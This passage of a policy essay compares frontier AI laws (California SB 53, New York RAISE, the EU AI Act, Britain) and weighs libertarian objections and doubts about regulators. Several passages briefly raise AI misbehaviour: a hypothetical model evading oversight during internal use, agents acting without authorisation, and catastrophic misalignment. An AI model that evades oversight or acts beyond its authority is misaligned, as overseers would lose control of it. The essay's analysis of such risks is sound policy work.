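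This also limits what the laws can achieve. A developer that promises little has little to comply with. SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its promises later by amending its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That requirement makes it hard to weaken a framework unnoticed, because rivals, journalists and employees can compare the two versions. The law's other effects will depend on the officials who apply it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices at this stage will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

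### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some of these duties do not apply to open-weight models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

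The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk if its abilities are comparable. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and must show compliance in another way.

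These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine providers. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The EU has postponed other parts of the act, which mainly concern high-risk uses of AI.

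| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE (amended) | EU AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, presumed |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
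| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |

The fines differ more than anything else in the table. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum. A company of that size would probably worry more about the publicity than about the Californian fine.

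Britain has no comparable statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles first. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The compact might shape later laws, but it would not itself give British officials the power to stop a model.

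### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in revenue trains a new model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a steady rate over 90 days. Its engineers use the model for two months, and then the company starts selling it in California and the EU. Suppose also that MONITOR and SAFE are both law in roughly their present form, and that SAFE's 18 months have passed.

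Training crosses the European threshold on day 3 and the Californian one on day 30, but both laws apply earlier. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use enough computing power to cross its threshold. The EU gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the EU's. Neither California nor the Commission can stop the training, and MONITOR requires approval for release, not for training. Under SAFE, however, a training run that exceeded a cap on computing power set by CAISI would break the law and expose the company to civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary could also order a halt if the model posed a serious and immediate danger.

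Suppose the engineers discover during the two months of internal use that the model can do most of the company's research with little help. SB 53 requires the company to manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. But the next summary for the Office of Emergency Services might not be due until after the release, and the office could not order the company to stop in any case. The Commission could do little either, because its powers to restrict or withdraw a model apply to models on the market, and a model used only by the company's researchers generally is not. MONITOR would let the company continue its internal research for as long as it delayed the release. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before the engineers got it, and CAISI could require human supervision of the research.

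Before release, the company's tests show that the model would give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. California would require the company to publish a summary of that assessment. If its framework says that it will not release such a model, a release would violate SB 53 and the attorney general could sue for the fine, but SB 53 lets no official forbid the release. If the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, the release may not violate SB 53. The EU would not require approval either. The Commission could demand that the company reduce the risk and could then restrict or withdraw the model, although it might have to act after sales had begun. Under MONITOR the regulator could refuse approval. Under SAFE the Commerce Secretary could block the release, and the government evaluators would already know the test results.

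The tests might instead miss the ability, and a user might find it a month after release. SB 53 does not treat the discovery of a dangerous ability as an incident in itself, so the company might have nothing to report until somebody had been harmed. The EU requires providers to keep assessing a model after release, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, which could lead to the model's withdrawal. The Commerce Secretary could use SAFE's emergency power, and the regulator under MONITOR could block the model as dangerous. The company could obey any of these orders within hours if the model ran only on its own servers. If it had published the weights, the orders would stop it from distributing the model further, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

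## The objection from economic liberty

Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, a developer must wait for a regulator to approve a finished model. Defenders of economic liberty think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argue that people may build things and sell them to willing buyers without asking permission, and that whoever wants to stop them must show that they are harming somebody. Under this presumption of liberty, a developer doesn't have to show that its model is useful, just as nobody has to justify opening a bookshop.

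The presumption still allows a good deal of law. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), a guide for state legislators from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), supports criminal penalties for distributing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. But it opposes mandatory licensing for developers of language models, on the grounds that any new rule should address "specific harmful conduct, not the underlying technology itself".

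### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, is the writer most closely associated with this position in AI policy. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he compared the two possible legal defaults, the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation, to red and green traffic lights. Many arrangements lie in between, but Thierer thinks the choice of default is crucial.

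The default matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under both principles, officials can stop a model they can prove is dangerous, and a developer can release one it can prove is safe. When neither can prove its case, as often happens with frontier models, the precautionary principle keeps the model off the market and permissionless innovation allows its release.

In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, Thierer called America's approach "try-first" and Europe's "regulate-first", and complained that Europe's treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". Four months earlier, Thierer had told another subcommittee that AI could be "born free", as the internet was in the 1990s, or born in a regulatory cage. The American digital economy had grown to more than $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million jobs by 2022. Those figures show that a lightly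 regulated industry can flourish. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which might help someone make a virus, a risk that websites in the 1990s did not pose.

Thierer accepts that AI companies should be subject to the law. The May testimony lists remedies that courts and agencies already have, including consumer protection and civil rights law, product recalls, and suits over defective products. All of these let developers act first and answer for the results afterwards. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Thierer's programme as enforcement of existing law plus "soft law", meaning industry self-regulation that government encourages but does not impose.

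Thierer also allows exceptions. In the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he said that some version of the precautionary principle has a stronger claim when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". In his September testimony, he asked Congress to let NIST and CAISI oversee the safety and security of frontier models, with more authority and money if they need it. He wanted this partly to keep the states out, arguing that state officials lack the necessary expertise and classified intelligence. Even so, the leading advocate of permissionless innovation accepts some federal supervision of frontier models and objects mainly to requiring permission.

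In 2026 Thierer responded to much stricter proposals than those of the year before. One bill included prison sentences of up to 20 years. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman called it an "unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech". Thierer also opposed an idea from Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who had said that the administration might allow the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, argued that delay can lead to deaths, as slow approval of medicines has, and asked who would define safety and how long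 the proof would take.

### The right to compute

Some legislators want to write the presumption of liberty into law. Montana became the first state to do so in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording resembles the strictest test American courts apply to laws that infringe constitutional rights, and the act presents computing as part of the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution.

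Its definitions are broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and networks, and government actions include any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice". A state licence for training large models would therefore have to pass the test. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive measure could serve. The act gives four examples:

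- requiring risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls
- acting against fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres

Nothing on this list concerns weapons or loss of control, but the list is open-ended, and a court would very probably accept preventing a pandemic as an interest of the highest order. Montana's lawyers would find it harder to show that no measure less restrictive than a licence would be enough.

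In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute give examples of what right-to-compute laws should prevent. Officials tell a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval, or a start-up cannot launch its software until it gets through a vague licensing process. They also object to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They concede that its computing thresholds were meant to catch only the largest developers, but they think the bill would have made it easier to regulate at any threshold later. That is a prediction about legislators, and nothing in the three bills before Congress comes close to the home server example.

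Supporters of right-to-compute laws also stress that these laws keep safeguards where they matter, citing Montana, but Montana's safeguard is weak. An early draft of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI. The final act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after deploying the system.

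The act would not hinder any of the federal bills, because one of its clauses leaves federal law unaffected. It mostly constrains state agencies, counties and cities. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later Montana legislature could pass a stricter AI law unless the courts agreed that the state constitution contains a right to compute. New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment, which would have bound later legislatures, but its House killed the proposal. An ordinary New Hampshire bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators also introduced bills in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* traced most of them to ALEC's model text and objected that they would set a very high legal bar for local governments.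 Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* noted that they were also convenient for companies building huge data centres.

The usual philosophical source for a presumption of liberty is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), but it supports the property argument less than one might expect. Mill held that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that a "definite risk of damage" is enough to take an act out of the province of liberty. He also called trade "a social act", since it affects people besides the seller, and he defended free trade on grounds other than individual liberty. Under Mill's principle, owning the computers does not by itself exempt a developer from restraint if its work poses a definite risk to others.

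One of Mill's examples, the sale of poisons, closely resembles the present dispute. Poisons have legitimate uses, but some buyers want them for murder, and sellers cannot easily tell which. Mill thought the law could make sellers label poisons and record who bought them, how much, and for what stated purpose. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. Applied to AI, his reasoning favours transparency duties and checks on customers over licensing. His willingness to put duties on honest chemists also rebuts the reply that only the criminal does the harm. But he could prefer the lighter measure partly because a poisoner can kill only a limited number of people and the chemist's records help the police catch him afterwards. Neither is true of a model that could help someone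 start a pandemic.

### Code as speech

The second argument from rights is that publishing a model, or letting people read its output, is a form of expression. Montana's Senate Republicans combined the two arguments when the Right to Compute Act became law, declaring in their announcement that "Computation is speech" (Schmauch, *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*).

If that is right, advance approval faces a serious legal problem in the United States. Courts are far more suspicious of a prior restraint, which requires the government's permission before someone speaks, than of a penalty afterwards. An article on the website of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, raised this problem for any approval scheme. Chilson and Thierer think that licensing "speech-generating tools" sounds very much like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

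They have a precedent of sorts in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required an export licence even to post the source code online. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without proper review by a court.

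The precedent is weaker than its fame suggests. The panel stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, so a court could accept *Junger* and still treat weights differently. Courts also haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's words are speech.

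The fear behind the argument depends only partly on how the courts classify weights, because officials who can delay a model can punish a company for what its model says about them. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that this risk of retaliation is especially high for products people use to create expressive content. The essay calls the administration's nominally voluntary testing, backed in June by export controls, a "licensing system in disguise". In October, Londoño added in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) compares approval with the review of books written by former national security officials,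 which has caused years of disputes over delay and legitimate speech. Unlike AI developers, however, those officials agreed to the review in return for access to secrets.

Lighter forms of supervision may affect speech too. In a commentary on a federal bill that relies on private verification organisations, the Cato Institute warned that voluntary standards, disclosures and zealous auditors could together push developers to restrict the lawful content their models produce. It suggested keeping the standards neutral about content and limiting them to a short list of catastrophic harms. Amodei's proposal would largely meet these conditions, because it limits the power to block to four dangers and forbids political favouritism.

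The best legal reply is that code does things as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the order targeted what the program did when a computer ran it. Such rules have to pass an easier test. They must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden much more speech than that purpose requires. A rule against releasing agents that can break into company networks unaided should meet this test fairly well.

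A model that explains to a novice how to grow a dangerous virus is harder to classify. A person, not a machine, has to carry out the instructions, so the output is much more like a forbidden book than a burglar's tool. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest for biological advice, where the case for acting before release is also strongest, and weakest for autonomous hacking. The government might still win. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. But officials would need evidence about the particular model, not just a general unease about powerful AI.

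The speech argument also has little bearing on what happens before release. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in the article on Encode's website, pointed out that many of the most worrying risks come from developers' internal use of their models. Toner concluded that barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would delay access for the public and independent experts. A rule on internal use, such as the testing in the SAFE draft, would be easier to defend in court than a barrier to release, because a company that uses a model for its own research is not addressing the public.

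### Small and open developers

The third argument is that requiring approval would keep some developers from even applying. Chilson and Thierer say that large companies can hire lawyers and survive a delayed release, while "startups, university labs and open-source developers cannot". Suppose that approval costs $5 million and takes six months. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the fee is 0.025% of a year's sales. A start-up with $10 million in the bank, enough to operate for a year, would spend half its money on the fee and half that year waiting for approval.

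Developers of open-weight models may earn nothing from a model, and they cannot promise a regulator that they will monitor how people use it. If other programmers modify the model, lawmakers must also decide whether each new version needs its own approval. Restricting such models would push researchers and small firms towards the few companies that rent out access to theirs. People who hold the liberty objection would count this as a loss whatever happened to prices, because a handful of companies would then set the terms on which everyone else could use a basic tool.

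Reason, the libertarian magazine, offers AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins in hours instead of years, as an example of what a permission requirement could have prevented. Taylor Barkley told the magazine that AlphaFold exists because researchers were free to publish imperfect versions openly and keep improving them. A law limited to general-purpose frontier models would not have covered AlphaFold, which is a specialised tool, so the example does not count against the proposals now before Congress. Reason was arguing against a bill that would make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous AI. Some defenders of liberty therefore object to strong rules that apply after harm has occurred as well as to those that apply before it. Without either kind of rule, strangers who suffer an accident that existing law does not cover would have no remedy.

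Small developers' supporters are suspicious even of voluntary review. Kristian Stout, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), approved of the June order's rejection of mandatory licensing but thought that its review process could still become a gate that favours incumbents. (Whether the incumbents would seek this deliberately is a question about regulatory capture.)

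Legislators have a simple answer, which is to exempt small companies. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and regulate large developers rather than individual models or their uses. A university that trained a capable model would then face no regulator. But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them. They may have a point, because many start-ups build their products on a large company's model and must also wait if its approval is late.

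The exemption also creates a safety risk. A small laboratory can publish weights that nobody can recall, and as training gets cheaper, its models could reach abilities that only the largest companies' models have today. A revenue threshold would let the laboratory release such a model without testing it. A threshold based on ability would require the test, but would also apply to universities and start-ups. Legislators cannot fully protect open science while also fully protecting the public from irreversible releases. How severe this conflict becomes depends on how quickly dangerous abilities become cheap to develop.

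Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, suggests a way to share the burden. Nozick considers a driver with epilepsy who might have a seizure at the wheel. He argues that other people may forbid this person to drive, even though the driver may never hurt anyone, but that they must then compensate the driver for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis, because they gain safety from the ban. He would not require compensation for someone forbidden to play Russian roulette with unwilling strangers, because that ban takes away no ordinary and important part of life.

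A university team that cannot publish its research looks more like the driver. Under Nozick's principle, the public would pay for the tests, and perhaps for losses from the delay if the model turned out to be safe. A trillion-dollar company with a model that helps people make viruses looks more like the roulette player. Compensation would make licensing affordable for small developers, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks publishing is a right the state may not take away, even with compensation.

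### Whether a risk is already a harm

Mill and Nozick both allow the state to restrain risky acts, so a defender of liberty can accept a good deal of supervision without giving up the principle. People can still disagree about how large a risk must be before the state may act. Thierer's five conditions for precaution are hard to meet, especially if a danger must meet all of them. Hacking with a frontier model is tangible, immediate and not improbable, but victims can often repair the damage. An engineered pandemic would be irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show that it is highly probable. On that strict reading, neither danger would justify requiring advance approval.

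The condition about probability matters most. The model in the earlier liability example has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so its expected damage is a hundred times that of a product certain to cause $1 billion in damage. Yet a test that requires harm to be highly probable favours the model. Like other supporters of supervision, Winter and Bullock cite externalities and competition as reasons not to leave such cases to the market.

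Nozick saw that a defender of liberty cannot treat every risk to others as a wrong. Driving, flying and keeping a dog all expose strangers to small risks, and a society that banned every risk whose harm the person imposing it could not compensate would have no real presumption of liberty left. Expected damage is also easy to inflate. If a 0.01% chance of disaster is enough to justify a restriction, an official can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Thierer makes the related complaint that basing policy on hypothetical worst cases prevents many good outcomes.

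Drivers expose each other to roughly equal risks and nearly all of them benefit from the arrangement, whereas a few frontier AI companies would be exposing everyone else, including people who will never use their products. Small risks also add up across releases. If each new model had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, and the industry released 20 a year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. The chance of disaster from any single release would be far below "highly probable", so a test applied to each release separately would permit all 200.

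These percentages are invented, and the lack of real ones is part of the dispute. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that generative AI involves uncertainty, where nobody can estimate the probabilities, so a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". This is a fair warning about certificates, but it gives no reason to think the models are safe. Developers can't estimate the probabilities either, so they can't assure the people a model might harm that it is safe.

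Government testing, which Thierer accepts, can reduce the ignorance without restraining anyone. A test can show that a model gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus, but not how many novices will try or whether one will succeed. People who would block a release only if harm were highly probable would still want to know both of those things, while people who think it wrong to expose strangers to that danger without their consent would block it on the test result alone.

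## The objection from doubt about regulators

Someone who accepts state supervision of AI in principle may still expect officials to do it badly. Even people who expect AI to become very powerful can have this doubt. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. Ball still thought most proposals for governing AI were premature, because heavy regulation could lock in poor outcomes.

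### What officials can know

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that nobody can gather in one place the knowledge an economy depends on, because it consists of countless facts about particular times and places that only the people there know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though most never learn why. A planner would first have to collect information about all the users' circumstances, many of which would have changed by then.

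A regulator deciding whether to approve a frontier model has a similar problem. It must weigh the model's dangers against the benefits people would lose by waiting, which depend on what millions of users would do with the model. The developer cannot tell the regulator what those uses would be, because users keep finding abilities the developer did not know about. Winter and Bullock give an older example of failed foresight. Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

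But prices reflect little of the harm to outsiders, so somebody has to test for it. A few companies also hold most of the knowledge about such dangers, so it is much easier to collect than what every tin user knows. Hayek himself accepted, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that the state may ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use. The knowledge problem is therefore modest for officials who test for a few named dangers, and much harder for those who must also judge what people would lose from a delay.

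They also need staff who understand the models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough of them. Private employers can pay many times a government salary. More funding would help, and Britain has given its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American testing centre, according to Winter and Bullock.

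### Capture and the charge against Anthropic

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each company gains $200 million and can afford excellent lobbyists, while each customer loses $10 and probably never hears of the rule. Stigler thought any industry with enough political power would use it to keep new competitors out.

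Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it too because it removed their competition for a day. The Baptists provided a respectable argument for a law that also made the bootleggers money. In the AI version of this argument, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the largest developers are the bootleggers.

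David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing", and Amodei said AI should be a matter of "policy over politics".

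Amodei gave a more specific answer in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reported Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. Sacks still objected, writing that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", like the American offices that license drivers, and would leave models waiting in long queues for approval.

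The Washington Examiner columnist Tiana Lowe Doescher attributed Anthropic's support for regulation to commercial interest. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026), she wrote that the company cannot afford to lose the industry's "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. That may well give Anthropic a motive, but it does not show that a particular law is bad. Anthropic would also suffer if a careless rival caused a disaster that turned the public against AI, so it could be both a Baptist, who sincerely supports regulation, and a bootlegger, who profits from it.

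Asking what each rule does to competitors is more useful. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, far above the threshold for the main duties in California's SB 53, so those duties apply to Anthropic but to almost none of the start-ups that might challenge it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Amodei said the company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

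Advance approval would apply to any developer that reached the frontier, including one that gave its weights away and undercut Anthropic's prices. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. But a regulator has most reason to refuse a release that nobody can reverse, so his approval scheme would probably stop some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Sacks's charge, which is weak against the transparency laws that Anthropic has supported, is stronger against the licensing it now wants.

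Research on regulation also suggests that capture is less inevitable than Stigler thought. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that Stigler's pattern is typical of laws that benefit a few firms and spread the cost widely. When a law burdens a few firms to protect everyone, as most frontier safety rules do, the firms usually fight it, and the danger of capture comes later, when the public has lost interest. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only weakens a rule that still does some good.

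Kahn makes a similar point about San Francisco, where large restaurant chains cope more easily with food safety rules but more than 3,000 restaurants still compete. The comparison is a little too favourable to regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model and there are already few frontier developers.

Industry can also use its influence to prevent regulation. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too much. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), The New Republic's Timothy Noah supports regulating AI but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic does have a capture strategy, it has not yet succeeded in Washington. Terry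 reported on 1 December 2026, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside the company.

### Definitions that miss or go out of date

Even an honest and expert agency could enforce a rule that fails to achieve its purpose. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) describe two ways this can happen. A rule may not fit the harm it was meant to prevent, or it may serve one aim at the expense of another, as when licensing improves safety but reduces competition. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that all four lacked agreed technical standards for officials to apply.

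Computing-power thresholds become less strict as methods improve, as would a cap under the SAFE draft. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, well below California's threshold.

A threshold in dollars can become outdated even faster. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, and the final training run for R1's underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but Winter and Bullock reasonably conclude that the bill's threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months.

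They propose letting an agency write and update the definition, which is much quicker than passing a new law. The EU does this in part, but its act fixes the model as the thing to regulate, so companies are often unsure whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own duties. Flexibility also gives officials more discretion, which other sceptics fear. Early drafts of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the $100 million limit to reassure start-ups.

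Representative Casar wants to ban "recursive self-improvement", which is harder to define than a large model. Lorica asks whether it would include using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. A broad ban would therefore prohibit everyday work at a frontier developer, while a narrow one might permit almost any degree of automation as long as a person signed off at the end.

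A law could instead base a limit on how much AI speeds up research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had made about two years' progress in one year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But METR's uncertainty was substantial, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence in case it helped competitors. Officials would need regular access to such evidence before they could enforce a limit, which is a reason to require reporting first.

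Some rules regulate a practice and so do not need to define intelligence. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, supports requiring developers to isolate their training systems, watch for unauthorised activity by agents and report serious incidents. An inspector can check whether a training system has access to the internet without deciding whether the model inside it is superintelligent.

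### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government works like a ratchet, growing in a crisis and shrinking afterwards, but not to its former size. One example is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War and President Biden used in 2023 to demand reports from AI companies.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this worry to AI in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They look for three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts against harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these marks a measure has, the more justification they require. An emergency order against releasing a model would have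 all three, while a licensing act passed by Congress would have the first two.

They also expect the demand for control to grow. AI will not be the last digital technology with both good and harmful uses, and a government that licenses models today could claim similar authority over the next one. They challenge supporters to say where regulation should stop, for instance whether it should restrict open-weight models or the movement of researchers between countries. Amodei's list of four dangers partly answers this, though he leaves room for stricter measures later.

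Governments do sometimes give powers up. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the United States eventually rolled back its restrictions on encryption, and Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. A sunset clause, which makes a power expire unless legislators renew it, can help but doesn't guarantee that the power will end. Congress attached one to the section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect telephone records, then renewed the section repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020.

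### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case against controlling AI development in their best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, but call it "normal" because they expect society to shape and absorb it as it has other powerful technologies. They would therefore mostly regulate how people use AI and strengthen the systems it might damage.

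The essay's argument begins with the time inventions take to change society. Companies must build products from a new capability, reorganise their work and satisfy existing regulators. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". If so, governments can watch problems develop and respond to them.

The essay also expects people to remain in control because organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled lesser ones reliably. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible would never get a more responsible job. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues an unintended goal, a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk to be zero. An asteroid posed a similarly uncertain risk in early 2025, when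 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements effectively ruled out a collision.

For the same reason, they reject calculations that multiply the size of a disaster by its probability, like the earlier 1% example. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

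Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model cannot tell a swindler's request for a persuasive email from a salesman's, because it has no access to the stolen addresses or the fake website. They would therefore counter phishing with email filters and safer browsers, and bioterrorism by screening orders for dangerous materials. Restricting the models themselves could deprive defenders of useful tools.

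They accept that competition can make companies careless, but they think regulators of particular industries can deal with this. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo's cautious approach succeeded and the less careful efforts at Cruise and Uber failed. They describe the regulation as light, yet they also say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. The example therefore supports letting officials withdraw permission, at least once a product is in use.

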